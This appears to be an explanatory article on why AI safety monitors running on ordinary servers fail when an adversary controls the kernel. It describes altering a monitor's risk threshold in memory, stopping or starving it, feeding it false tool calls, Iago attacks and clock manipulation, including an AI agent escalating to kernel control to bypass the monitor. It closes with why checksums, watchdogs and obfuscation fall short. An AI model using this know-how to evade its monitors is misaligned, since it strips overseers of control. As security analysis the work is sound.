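# Operating-system compromise as a limit on software-enforced AI safety controls

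## What a software safety control depends on

A software-enforced AI safety control is a program that monitors an AI system and limits what it can do. Some controls read a language model's input and output text. Others check each action a model proposes before it runs, or keep a record for people to read later. Many run on the same computer as the AI system, under the same operating system, so whoever controls the operating system can alter them, stop them or feed them false data.

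The problem predates AI agents. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, warned the US Air Force that a single hostile user of a shared computer could modify the operating system and so bypass or suspend its security controls. Engineers disagree about how to solve the problem for AI systems. Some want to harden the software boundary around the control, some want the processor to isolate it, and others want to move it onto separate hardware. Still others consider isolation secondary, arguing that even a perfectly protected control does little good if its policy is wrong, if it misses much of what the AI system does, or if the system's own aims are bad.

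### From the application down to the hardware

An application is a program that does something for a user, such as a web browser, a database or an AI agent. While it runs, the operating system keeps track of it as a process, which is the running program together with its memory, open files and permissions. The kernel is the most privileged part of the operating system, and it controls memory, scheduling and devices for every process on the machine.

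Programs run fastest directly on the processor, but a program with unrestricted control of it could read any file and never let another program run. The standard solution, described in Arpaci-Dusseau's textbook chapter *Mechanism* (2019), relies on the processor having at least two privilege levels. Applications run in user mode, where trying to operate the disk directly raises an exception, and the operating system will probably kill the process. Kernel mode has no such limits. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, code running in kernel mode can read or write any memory, use any device, read or write any disk sector, and send or read any network packet.

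An application uses a system call to request services such as opening a file or a network connection. It puts the number of the service in an agreed place and executes a trap instruction, which in one step raises the privilege level and jumps to an entry point in the kernel that the kernel set at startup. The kernel checks the request, carries it out if the rules permit, and returns to the application at the lower privilege level. Because the application cannot choose the entry point, it cannot skip the kernel's checks. Even if a process never makes a system call, a hardware timer interrupts it every few milliseconds and returns control to the kernel, which picks the next process to run. A process therefore runs only when the kernel schedules it.

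Virtual memory keeps processes out of one another's data. Each process uses its own set of addresses, which a page table translates into locations in physical memory. The kernel writes the page tables so that an application reaches only its own memory, and only code in the privileged mode can change them, according to MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 3* (2025). Memory protection requires both page tables and privilege levels, according to course notes from the University of San Francisco (2026). Without page tables, an application could read the kernel's data with an ordinary instruction, and without privilege levels it could install its own page table, "which is the same as owning the machine".

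None of this protects a process from the kernel. According to MIT, operating-system designers assume that application code is actively malicious and that kernel code is trustworthy, though any kernel bug may be a security hole. The page tables stop a process from reading the kernel's memory but let the kernel read the process's. Kernel memory usually includes all of the machine's physical memory, according to *Mechanism*, and a safety monitor that runs as a process is in that memory, along with every number it relies on.

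A hypervisor may run beneath the kernel. It runs virtual machines and has more privilege than the operating systems inside them. Such programs were already in use in 1972, when Anderson described one as "an operating system for running an operating system". Firmware sits below the hypervisor. It is the software that ships in the machine's chips and prepares the hardware before any operating system loads. Processors based on RISC-V, an open design common in teaching, start in "machine mode" with full privilege. *User mode, supervisor mode, and system calls*, a guide to the teaching system xv6, explains that xv6 runs in machine mode only briefly before it changes to the less privileged mode its kernel uses. RISC-V also has an optional extension for hypervisors, and Arm processors number their privilege levels from EL0 to EL3.

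The hardware is at the bottom and enforces all these levels. On an ordinary machine, each layer can read or change what happens in the layers above it, so a program depends on every layer below its own. Trusted execution environments try to reduce this dependence by having the processor protect a region of computation from the kernel and the hypervisor.

### The trusted computing base

Security engineers call the things a protection depends on its trusted computing base. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes this as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", and contrasts it with the much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, instead defines it as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software,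 that together enforce a security policy.

The two definitions differ on components such as network drivers, which are not designed as protection mechanisms. Linux, like many other kernels, is a single large program with no isolation between its parts, so a faulty driver can undo every check in the system. For AI controls, the first definition is the useful one. Under it, a component belongs to the trusted computing base if its failure can break the security property in question, whatever its designers intended it to do. "Trusted" here means that people have to rely on the component, whether or not it deserves their trust.

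The trusted computing base also depends on which property is being protected. Lampson and colleagues give the example of a digitally signed message in untrusted storage. Anyone who fetches the message can still check who signed it, so the storage is outside the trusted computing base for authenticity. If the property were guaranteed delivery, the storage would be inside the base, because it could lose the message. They also ask that a system be "fail-secure", meaning that a failure in an untrusted component may cause the system to wrongly deny access but will not cause it to wrongly grant access. The equivalent for an AI control is a fail-closed design, in which an action cannot proceed without a valid approval.

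### Anderson's reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of those people would be writing and running programs of their own. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what its user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Whatever does the checking has to meet three requirements:

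1. It must be tamper-proof. Once someone can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
2. It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that the check works in every case.

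Anderson tested these requirements against GCOS III, a commercial system of the day. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the reference monitor instead would have meant analysing between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson took several successful penetration exercises as sufficient evidence that the system was not tamper-proof.

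A safety monitor installed on an ordinary server today does not meet Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor, whether or not the kernel is counted as part of it. If the monitor alone is the reference monitor, the kernel operates outside its checks, but Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) requires the checks to apply to the operating system itself. If the kernel is included, the whole is too large to verify. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which audits AI agents against Anderson's criteria, cites the small, verified kernel seL4 as evidence that a real kernel can meet the third requirement, that a reference monitor be small enough to verify. However, most general-purpose servers run much larger kernels.

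### Which controls count

Many of these controls act on tool calls, which are requests from a language model to run a program, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. An AI agent is a system that works through a task by making tool calls one after another. The table lists the main kinds of software-enforced control and what each needs from the kernel when it runs as an ordinary process.

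| Control | What it does | What it needs from the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Input or output classifier | Scores text entering or leaving the model for forbidden content | Delivery of the real text; memory for the classifier's parameters |
| Tool-call filter | Checks each proposed action before it happens | Delivery of the call, and of the verdict |
| Activity monitor | Watches what processes do, such as opening files or connections | Accurate reports of those events |
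| Logger | Keeps a record of actions and decisions | A working path to the disk |
| Stop command | Ends the agent's process or withdraws its permissions | Delivery of the command and the actual ending of the process |

The list excludes instructions in a model's prompt because the model can fail to follow them. *Ring-0 by Default* argues that only defences outside the model can be non-bypassable and tamper-proof, but adds that an outside check is non-bypassable only for the path it covers. It also notes that a monitor that is itself a model has to read the text of the action it judges, so the agent keeps some influence over the monitor.

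The assumptions behind recent designs of this kind are fairly explicit. *Kairos* (2026) routes all of an agent's effects on the outside world through a small, fixed set of channels, and no effect becomes irreversible until a monitor releases it. The design allows for a fully adversarial agent that tries to mislead the monitor, but it assumes that the host machine and the monitor are correct. *Agenra* (2026) checks tool calls with a core whose functions have mathematical proofs, but the compiler and runtime must still be trusted. The boundary between agent and monitor lies inside a single process and does not isolate arbitrary Python code. The proofs also do not cover the data the monitor looks up, so a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even when the monitor follows its rules correctly.

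*Right to History* (2026) describes a logger that stores events in a Merkle tree, a structure in which changing any old record changes a short fingerprint of the whole log. The design treats the logger's core program (which the paper calls a kernel), the processor and the storage as trusted, and the agent as untrusted. If the core program runs on an ordinary operating system, the operating system's kernel is also part of the trusted computing base.

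These boundaries are sensible when the adversary is an agent confined to its own process. They also mean that the guarantees no longer hold on a compromised host, which is a machine where an adversary controls the kernel or anything more privileged than the kernel.

### A monitored agent on one server

For example, an AI agent might run as a process on a server while a second process, the monitor, reads each tool call the agent proposes. The monitor scores the call's risk from 0 to 1, blocks any call that scores above 0.8, and writes a log. It might score a request to read a test file at 0.05 and allow it, but score a request to email the customer database to an unknown address at 0.93 and block it.

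The example is a simple case of a cycle that *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) sets out formally. Let $s_k$ be the state of the agent's environment at step $k$ and $t_k$ the tool call that the agent proposes. The monitor suspends execution and works out the state that the call would produce,

$$s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k),$$

where $\Delta$ is a function from a state and a call to the next state. A policy $\Pi$ then rules on the result. If $\Pi(s'_{k+1}) = \text{Block}$, the monitor discards the projection, the state stays as it was ($s_{k+1} = s_k$), and the agent receives feedback so that it can try something else. Otherwise the tool runs and $s_{k+1} = s'_{k+1}$. On the example server the policy is just a threshold: block if the risk score $r$ exceeds 0.8.

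The agent and the monitor are separate processes, so the kernel carries each call from one to the other. The monitor's code, its scoring model and the 0.8 threshold all sit in memory that the kernel's page tables assign. The monitor computes the score when the kernel gives it processor time. The kernel then carries the verdict back and writes the log entry to disk. For the property "no call scoring above 0.8 runs", the trusted computing base therefore contains the monitor, whatever program executes the approved calls, the kernel, the hypervisor if there is one, the firmware and the hardware. It excludes the agent, as it should.

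That property is narrower than safety. A harmful call that scores 0.6 goes through with every layer working perfectly.

### Four adversaries

An outside intruder who wants to defeat the monitor starts with no authority on the server and has to gain access over the network. Anderson called this external penetration, and most computer security in 1972 consisted of barriers against it.

The AI agent starts inside the barrier, with legitimate use of its own process and tools. It is the nearest modern counterpart to Anderson's malicious user, who has legitimate access and may run arbitrary programs. The agent need not have hostile aims itself. *Agenra*, for instance, considers an attacker who steers the agent's calls by planting instructions in documents, messages or tool results.

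The machine's operator, meaning its administrator or the cloud company that owns it, already controls the kernel or the hypervisor and doesn't need to break in. Often the operator also installed the monitor, and then it makes little sense to defend the monitor against them. That defense matters when somebody else relies on the control, such as a regulator or a developer whose model runs on rented machines. Anderson worried about a related group, the people who build and maintain a system and could plant a hidden "trap door" in it. He mainly proposed having people with security clearances write the security functions in a secure environment.

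Someone with physical access can reach the memory chips, disks and cables without going through any software. Anderson stated that the reference monitor concept assumes adequate physical security and properly working hardware, so it was never meant to stop such an attacker.

The agent's position can change during an attack. An agent that controls only its own process can propose any call, word it to look harmless and lie about its purpose. On a correctly configured server it cannot write to the monitor's memory or edit the log, so it has to get a harmful call scored at 0.8 or below, or find an action that never passes through the monitor. An agent running under an administrator's account can do much more, since on many systems an administrator can stop other users' processes and load code into the kernel. An agent with an ordinary account would first need a flaw in the kernel or a mistake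 in the server's configuration to gain those powers. An agent that controls the kernel has the same authority over the monitor as a hostile operator and can bypass the 0.8 threshold.

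## How a compromised kernel defeats the monitor above it

An adversary who controls the kernel can change the monitor's memory, stop its process, or give it false data while it runs normally. Each attack leaves different evidence, and a protection that stops one may not stop another. Encrypting the monitor's memory, for example, keeps the kernel from editing the 0.8 threshold but does not force the kernel to deliver the agent's real tool calls.

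### Changing the monitor's memory

A page table works in pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes each, and matches each virtual page to a page of physical memory, known as a frame. Suppose the monitor keeps its threshold at virtual address 20,488. That is 5 × 4,096 + 8, so the number starts 8 bytes into virtual page 5. If the page table maps page 5 to frame 300, the processor's memory management unit works out the physical address as

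$$300 \times 4{,}096 + 8 = 1{,}228{,}808.$$

The agent can use address 20,488 too, but its own page table maps page 5 to a different frame, or to none, so the agent never reaches the threshold. Each entry in the table also has permission bits, which can make a page read-only, according to *Page Tables* in the Linux kernel documentation.

The kernel writes those bits and also has its own route to the same memory, so they don't confine it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Management* describes a region of the kernel's address space that maps all physical memory directly. Frame 300 therefore has an address in the kernel's address space as well as in the monitor's, and making page 5 read-only for the monitor doesn't make the frame read-only for the kernel.

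Risk scores never exceed 1, so if an adversary changes the stored threshold from 0.8 to 1.1, the monitor approves everything. The request to email the customer database still scores 0.93, but the monitor now approves it. The monitor's program file is identical to the one its developers shipped, so comparing it with a known good copy finds no difference. The program's instructions in memory are also unchanged, because the threshold is data. The process keeps running and answers every request on time.

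The log now contains a call with a score of 0.93 and the verdict "allow", which a reviewer who knows the threshold should notice. An adversary could avoid this by changing the classifier's parameters so that dangerous calls score low. An adversary who can read the memory could also copy the classifier, which would help them find harmful calls that score below 0.8. A monitor that checks its own memory has the same weakness, because the kernel can change the checking code too.

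### Stopping the monitor

The kernel also controls whether the monitor runs. Linux notifies processes of events through signals, most of which a program can ignore or handle in its own way. According to the Linux man-pages' *signal(7)*, however, a program cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, which kills it, or SIGSTOP, which suspends it.

Linux can also kill a whole group of processes, freeze it, or cap its processor time, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* explains. The cap applies per period, by default a tenth of a second, so a group limited to one millisecond per period gets 1% of one processor. Under that cap, a monitor that needs 50 milliseconds of processor time to score a call takes about five seconds per score. These are ordinary features for managing shared machines. An adversary inside the kernel doesn't need them, since the kernel can leave the monitor out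 of its schedule.

| What happens to the monitor | What the server's process list shows | What another machine sees |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | No monitor, unless something restarts it | Its messages stop and its connections close |
| Suspended | A monitor that exists but is not running | Its messages stop, though connections may stay open |
| Starved of processor time | A monitor that appears to be running | Its messages arrive late, as from an overloaded server |

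The middle column assumes that the kernel has not been compromised. A compromised kernel can keep a monitor in the process list after it has stopped running. Linux records how long it has frozen or throttled a group of processes, but the same kernel reports those times and can falsify them.

All three cases can also have innocent causes. Linux kills lower-priority processes when memory runs out, for instance, so a dead monitor doesn't prove an attack. The monitor may have no sign that anything happened. The Linux kernel documentation's *Cgroup Freezer* describes a freeze that the frozen processes cannot observe starting or ending. The monitor could later detect the gap by checking a clock, but it normally gets the time from the kernel.

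An observer on another machine can require a message from the monitor every few seconds and investigate when one doesn't arrive. But receiving a message doesn't prove the monitor is running, because a compromised kernel could send it instead. Signing the messages wouldn't prevent this on an ordinary server, where the kernel can read the signing key from the monitor's memory.

If the server runs calls that have no verdict, the agent can act unchecked while the monitor is stopped. A fail-closed server holds those calls, but the program that executes them runs under the same compromised kernel, which can give that program a false approval.

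### Giving the monitor false data

Input redirection works even if nobody has altered or stopped the monitor. Suppose the agent again asks to email the customer database to an unknown address. The compromised kernel instead gives the monitor a request to read a test file. The monitor scores that request at 0.05 and approves it. The kernel then passes the approval and the original request to the program that executes calls, which sends the email.

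This is the hardest of the attacks to notice because the monitor is working correctly. Its code and threshold are intact, it replies on time, and 0.05 is the right score for the call it received. The log records that the agent read a test file. A reviewer who has only the log will find nothing odd, whereas a changed threshold leaves a suspicious entry and a monitor that has stopped leaves a gap. If an engineer tested the monitor with a dangerous call, it would block the call as long as the kernel delivered it unaltered.

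The kernel also controls everything the monitor sends out. It can change "block" to "allow" before the decision reaches the program that executes calls. It can also report that a log entry reached the disk when it didn't, or drop an alert to the security team. A tamper-evident log can reveal changes to the records it holds, but it won't include any that the kernel kept from reaching it.

Kernel rootkits are malicious programs that run inside the kernel. *Kernel-level Rootkit Detection, Prevention and Behavior Profiling* (2023), a survey, reports that they commonly change what system calls do. The survey is about ordinary computers, but an AI monitor that gets its data through system calls is exposed to the same interference.

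### Ports and Garfinkel on untrusted operating systems

*Towards Application Security on Untrusted Operating Systems* (Ports and Garfinkel, 2008) examines what a malicious operating system can still do to a program, such as a monitor, whose memory is protected. It starts from Overshadow, a system Ports and Garfinkel helped build. Overshadow uses a hypervisor that gives an application its normal view of memory but gives the operating system only encrypted pages (Chen, Subrahmanyam and colleagues, *Overshadow*). The hypervisor also keeps a hash of each page, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change, so it can detect any alteration. The operating system can still move pages to disk and back, but it cannot read their contents.

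With this protection, a program that never interacted with the operating system would execute correctly, although the operating system "could simply stop scheduling the application". But any non-trivial program makes system calls, and their results influence what it does next. Ports and Garfinkel examined how each of the main operating-system services could mislead a protected application. Most of their cases also apply to an AI monitor.

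Encryption and hashes keep the operating system from forging a policy file for the monitor to load, but they don't by themselves stop it from supplying last month's genuine policy. Overshadow guards against this with a counter that shows whether a file is current. The operating system can also substitute one valid protected file for another. In Ports and Garfinkel's example, a web server requests its home page and receives the file containing its private key. A monitor could similarly request the production policy and get a looser one meant for testing. Ports and Garfinkel proposed a small trusted program to keep track of which name belongs to which file.

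Later research found further gaps in file protection. *BesFS* (2018) shows that inconsistent return values can make an application do the wrong thing without crashing, even when the file system encrypts its data. *Securing Access to Untrusted Services From TEEs with GateKeeper* (2022) points out that an operating system can return every file's contents correctly and still misbehave, for example by creating a new file when a program asked for a link to an existing one. If a monitor's blocklist was supposed to be one file with two names, an update made under the first name would then not appear under the second.

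The operating system can read, alter, drop, delay, reorder or forge messages between processes, which on the example server include every tool call and every verdict. Ports and Garfinkel proposed passing these messages through memory that the hypervisor protects, and using the operating system only to wake the recipient. This keeps the messages secret, intact and in order, but the operating system can still prevent them from arriving.

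A malicious operating system can speed up the clock, slow it down or turn it back. Suppose the monitor allows an agent ten emails an hour. If the monitor's clock runs at six times normal speed, a new "hour" begins every ten minutes and the agent can send sixty emails in a real hour. Slowing the clock extends temporary permissions. Ports and Garfinkel saw little alternative to trusted sources outside the operating system for both the time and the random numbers that cryptography needs.

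The researchers were less worried about the network, because many applications already treat it as hostile and use cryptographic protocols. Error codes are harder to deal with. A trusted record of file names can reveal whether a "no such file" error is genuine, but the application often can't verify a report that the network is unreachable. They found that most programs respond to an error by ignoring it, trying again or stopping, which usually doesn't expose secret data. But ignoring an error can be dangerous for a monitor. If the monitor checks email recipients against an online directory and allows the call when it can't reach the directory, one false error code is enough to get the email approved.

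Ports and Garfinkel's general remedy was to check the operating system's results instead of doing its work. Suppose two threads share a lock that only one may hold at a time. A trusted component can leave the queue of waiting threads to the operating system, keep a flag in protected memory, and confirm each time a thread acquires the lock that no other thread holds it. They argued that such checking is often easier than implementing the service. Overshadow needed fewer than 20,000 lines of code to protect memory, files and control flow, whereas a typical operating system has millions.

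### Iago attacks

*Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) identified a more serious problem, in which a malicious kernel manipulates the return values of a protected program's system calls to make the program undermine its own security. The attack is named after the character in *Othello* who ruins people by deceiving them.

In Checkoway and Shacham's threat model, the program and its libraries are unmodified, and a protection system like Overshadow keeps the kernel from reading or changing the program's memory. The kernel still handles the program's system calls and can return any value. Checkoway and Shacham looked mainly at single numbers, such as the count of bytes read, rather than the data itself. They left out denial of service because a malicious kernel can always crash or refuse to start. In experiments on Linux, they found that false return values could make many ordinary programs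 carry out computations chosen by the attacker.

False input can give the kernel back the control over an AI monitor that memory protection took away. Ports and Garfinkel had mostly considered an operating system that gives wrong answers about files, time or messages, and a well-written monitor might tolerate many of those. In an Iago attack, the kernel can return a number that causes the monitor's code to overwrite its own memory, and the harm may not depend on what the number means as an answer. The adversary can then change the monitor's threshold without the kernel accessing the page where it is stored.

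Checkoway and Shacham gave several reasons why this is hard to prevent. The system call interface was never meant for parties that distrust each other. Every layer of a program makes system calls, including libraries the program's author may never have read. Programs also use the results for unexpected purposes. One popular web server used its process number, which identifies a running program, to help keep its random numbers from repeating. Ports and Garfinkel had proposed guaranteeing that the number is right for delivering signals, but that doesn't prevent the number from repeating.

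Ports and Garfinkel held that checking an answer is easier than producing it. In "Iago Attacks," Checkoway and Shacham did not reject this view, but they argued that the difference in difficulty may be smaller than people had thought, at least for complex services. To check how the kernel manages memory, for instance, the checker may need a complete understanding of the kernel's own methods and records. Checkoway and Shacham left open whether a checker could work with a fixed amount of stored information or would have to remember more and more of the kernel's past answers. They also did not claim to have broken Overshadow, which might have had special handling that they overlooked.

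They advised writing software specifically for untrusted kernels, with a narrow interface, because protecting arbitrary existing programs might be too ambitious. Many AI monitors would be hard to build this way. A small program that compares a tool call with a fixed list could probably run with few system calls. But a monitor that runs a language model usually depends on large general-purpose libraries, and someone would have to review or replace every system call those libraries make.

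Designers of trusted execution environments still face this problem. *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) isolates the cryptographic parts of a program on Arm processors. It replaces their sensitive system calls with secure versions and checks that a returned length does not exceed the space available. *PRA-TLS* (2026) notes that a compromised program outside a protected region can tamper with the values that pass in and out, and call the protected functions in the wrong order.

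### Why the monitor cannot tell a safe world from an unsafe one

Fixing each system call would leave a more general problem. Checkoway and Shacham observe that an ordinary process interacts with the outside world only through the kernel. If the kernel supplies everything the monitor sees, it can supply the same view whether the world is safe or unsafe, leaving the monitor no way to distinguish the two.

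Let $m_0$ be the monitor's state when it starts, including its code, its scoring model and its threshold. Let $v$ be its view, meaning everything the kernel delivers to it over some period: tool calls, file contents, clock readings and network replies. The verdict is a function of the two,

$$d = f(m_0, v).$$

In the safe world, the agent does harmless work and the kernel gives the monitor an accurate view, $v_{\text{safe}}$. In the unsafe world, the agent steals the customer database, but the compromised kernel still gives the monitor $v_{\text{safe}}$. The monitor computes $f(m_0, v_{\text{safe}})$ in both worlds and reaches the same decision, so it must either allow both the theft and the harmless work or block both.

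If the monitor makes some of its decisions at random, the verdicts may differ from run to run, but their probabilities are still equal:

$$P(\text{block} \mid \text{unsafe}) = P(\text{block} \mid \text{safe}).$$

While a compromised kernel disguises harmful calls as harmless ones, the monitor's detection rate equals its false alarm rate. A monitor that wrongly blocks 1 in 100 harmless calls will block only 1 in 100 disguised harmful ones. Training a better classifier doesn't change this, because one that wrongly blocks only 1 in 1,000 harmless calls will also catch only 1 in 1,000 disguised harmful ones.

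The monitor can run its own checks, for example by opening a file to see whether the agent changed it. The kernel then has to return the results it would return in the safe world, and keep them consistent with one another. It might do this by running a harmless copy of the agent's work and showing the monitor that copy. This could be difficult in practice, and a careless adversary might make mistakes. But a safety control can't rely on such mistakes, and the monitor has no independent record to check the results against.

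The kernel can do all of this without touching the monitor's memory, so the argument applies even to a perfectly isolated monitor if all of its information comes through the kernel. The argument fails where the monitor has information that the kernel cannot forge.

### Signed inputs from outside

A digital signature is one way for the monitor to get information that the kernel can't forge. If the company's security team signs the monitor's policy file on a separate machine, the kernel on the server doesn't have the team's key and can't produce a validly signed policy with an altered threshold, such as 1.1. It can still withhold the file or supply an old signed version. To rule out old replies, the monitor can send the signer a fresh random number and require the signed reply to include it. The number must come from a source other than the kernel.

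Signing a monitor's inputs does little to protect it from a compromised kernel on an ordinary host. The monitor checks signatures using code and a public key in its own memory, and the kernel can change either one or change the result from "invalid" to "valid". Signed inputs become useful once something other than the kernel protects the monitor's memory.

Even then they cover only part of what the monitor needs. *Ringmaster* (2026), which lets protected programs on Arm processors use an untrusted operating system's services, says that encryption and authentication can mitigate many Iago attacks involving files and the network. It warns against blindly trusting data from the host's devices and processes in safety-critical operations. On the example server, the agent is one of those processes, so the warning applies to the tool call, which is the data that matters most to the monitor. Having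 the agent sign its calls wouldn't help, because the kernel can read the agent's key and forge signatures. The signature would be more trustworthy if the agent also ran in a protected environment, but it would still prove only where the call came from, not that the agent described its purpose honestly.

### Secrets the kernel cannot read

On an ordinary server, the kernel can read any secret the monitor stores, but some processors can protect secrets from it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential audits of AI systems, explains that the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into such a chip, which can then sign a report on the software it has loaded. Neither the host nor the cloud operator can forge the report.

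A protected monitor can use a secret of its own to set up an encrypted channel to a trusted party elsewhere. The kernel carries the messages but cannot read them or forge convincing replies, so it can no longer fake everything the monitor sees. It can still block messages, and the monitor cannot distinguish this from an ordinary network failure. If the monitor blocks the call whenever a reply is missing, an adversary can stop the agent from working but can't obtain an approval that depends on the reply.

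The monitor can also use protected memory to check some of the kernel's answers. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) studies programs that run partly inside a protected region and partly on an untrusted host. In one example, the protected part stores a table and asks the host which slot contains key 33. An honest host answers with slot 2, which contains the value 3. A malicious host answers with slot 0, and without a check the program returns the value 1, which belongs to key 11. The protected part can catch this by checking whether the suggested slot holds key 33, because the host cannot change the table. In every program the paper proves safe, the protected part either checks a value from the host in this way or does not use it.

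This works because the protected part already has the right answer in its table and only needs help finding it. A monitor can use the same method for its policies and its records of past approvals, but it has no such table for the agent's current actions, which are what it has to determine. A secret can prove that a message came from a trusted party, but it can't make the kernel report truthfully which file a process has just opened.

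### Clocks that bypass the kernel

The argument also assumes that the monitor sees only what the kernel supplies. A processor might provide some facts directly, such as the time, but trustworthy time is hard to get. Intel's SGX, which protects part of an application from the operating system, once included a trusted time service, but it has been unavailable since 2020, according to *COoL-TEE* (2025). Processors also have a counter that rises at a fixed rate. *TriHaRd* (2025) reports that the operating system can change its value and that a hypervisor can shift or scale what a virtual machine reads from it. Remote time servers avoid the local counter, but their replies usually pass through the untrusted operating system on the way from the network card to protected software, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks.

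A newer version of SGX lets a protected program read the counter without going through the operating system. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) points out that a malicious hypervisor can still interfere and that the operating system can interrupt the program at any time. The monitor might read the correct time and confirm that a permission is valid for another minute, then be suspended for an hour before it sends its approval. An earlier design called T3E gets timestamps from a separate security chip and limits how often the program may use each one, so that a delayed timestamp runs out of uses. The limit is hard to choose because a low one stalls legitimate programs and a high one leaves room for delay.

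### Evidence from beyond the server

The kernel controls what the monitor sees, but it doesn't control records kept outside the server. In the running example, the company's email provider has its own record of the stolen database leaving the server. Suppose the provider sends a signed count of the day's messages to a monitor whose memory the kernel cannot change. If the count is 41 and the monitor approved only 40, a message got past it. The kernel can withhold the count, which is itself suspicious, but it can't change 41 to 40. However, this check can reveal the theft only after the email has been sent.

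## What a monitor can do to protect itself

Software companies have long tried to keep their programs intact on machines that other people control, first to prevent illicit copying and later to resist malicious software. Developers of AI monitors can borrow most of their methods, which make attacks harder or easier to notice. Only the forward-secure log keeps a firm guarantee against an adversary who controls the kernel, and only for records from before the compromise.

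### Self-checksums

A checksum is a short value computed from data and used to detect changes to it. A self-checking program computes checksums of its own code as it runs and compares them with values its developers computed when they built it. If an adversary rewrote the instruction that compares a risk score with 0.8, a self-checking monitor would find that the checksum didn't match and could refuse to continue.

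A single check is fairly easy to find and disable, so designers use many. *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2005) describes programs that may hide hundreds of checks in their ordinary code. The checks cover overlapping regions, so an attacker has to disable almost all of them at once. In some designs the program also uses the checksums in its later calculations, so a wrong value causes a mysterious failure long after the check. These checks cover only code and data that stay fixed while the program runs, which could include the 0.8 threshold but not a running count of the agent's emails.

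Wurster and colleagues found an assumption that all these designs share. Let $D(x)$ be what a program gets when it reads memory address $x$ as data, and let $I(x)$ be what the processor fetches when it executes the instruction at $x$. The program computes its checksum from $D(x)$, while its behaviour depends on $I(x)$. The check is therefore worthless unless

$$D(x) = I(x).$$

On some processors, an adversary who controls the kernel can make a program that checks its own code read an untouched copy while the processor runs an altered one.

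This finding showed that self-checksums hinder an attacker much less than intended. Previously, an attacker had to work out each program's network of checks or run the program in an emulator, which is much slower than a real processor. The new attack barely slowed the program, and one tool for a given operating system worked against every program that relied on self-checksums. A second paper, *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005), extended the result to most general-purpose processors of the time, including the x86, AMD64 and ARM families.

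In a reply presented that December, Jonathon Giffin, Mihai Christodorescu and Louis Kruger proposed strengthening self-checksums with self-modifying code, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Software Tamper Resistance Paper Appeared at ACSAC 2005* (2005). A program that rewrites one of its instructions and then executes it can detect whether the write and the execution reached different copies of the code. But an attacker can adapt the kernel in response, and Wurster and colleagues expected such an arms race to favour attackers, who can change their tools faster than a vendor can update software already in use. No checksum of the code would reveal input redirection either.

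### Watchdogs

A watchdog is a program that checks whether another program is running and restarts it if it has stopped. Two processes can act as watchdogs for each other. If each checks the other once a second, an adversary who can kill ordinary processes has to stop the second before it next checks on the first. This hinders a clumsy intruder and also handles ordinary crashes.

Adding more watchdogs helps only against failures that are independent of one another. Suppose each of $n$ watchdogs has a probability $p$ of failing by itself in a given month, and there is a probability $c$ that an adversary compromises the kernel and stops all of them. The probability that every watchdog fails is then

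$$P(\text{all fail}) = c + (1-c)\,p^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $c = 0.001$, figures chosen only for illustration, one watchdog gives a failure probability of about 1.1%, and two give about 0.11%. A third reduces it only to 0.1001%, and adding more can't bring it below 0.1%, because they all depend on the same kernel to schedule them.

A compromised kernel can defeat the processes that check whether a monitor is running without stopping them, because it can keep a stopped monitor in the process list that they check. Many computers also have a hardware watchdog timer, which restarts the machine unless software resets the timer at regular intervals. The timer catches a kernel that has crashed, but a compromised kernel can keep resetting it.

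### Obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program to make it hard to understand without changing what it does. An adversary who opened an obfuscated monitor would have trouble finding the threshold or working out which of the classifier's millions of numbers make it score database theft as risky. Wurster and colleagues treat obfuscation as a separate goal from tamper resistance. Obfuscation hinders intelligent changes because the attacker has to understand the program first, but it generally does not detect changes directly.

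The strongest standard cryptographers have defined for obfuscation is the virtual black box. An obfuscated program meets this standard if someone who has its code can efficiently compute nothing more from it than they could by sending the program inputs and looking at the outputs. In 2001 cryptographers proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

Their proof constructs functions that no method can hide. The core of it uses two functions built around secret numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

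$$C(x) = \begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } x = \alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad T(P) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(\alpha) = \beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$T$ takes a program as input. Someone who holds any working code for $C$, however scrambled, can run $T$ on that code and get 1. If the code instead computed a function that always returns 0, $T$ would return 0, so anyone who holds the code can tell which of the two functions it computes. Someone who can only send inputs to $C$ almost certainly couldn't tell, because they have no program to give to $T$ and would see only zeros unless they guessed $\alpha$, and a 128-bit $\alpha$ has $2^{128}$ possible values.

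The proof shows that no obfuscator can protect every program. It relies on functions contrived for the purpose, so it may still be possible to obfuscate large classes of ordinary programs, perhaps including some monitors, to the same standard. The proof also does not rule out weaker obfuscation that only slows an attacker down.

For a monitor on a compromised host, the theorem matters less than it may seem to, because the kernel would still control the inputs and outputs of a perfect virtual black box containing the classifier and the threshold. The kernel could also submit thousands of harmful calls to the box until one scored below 0.8. An adversary with unlimited access can learn the monitor's decisions even if obfuscation hides how it reaches them.

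### Timing-based attestation

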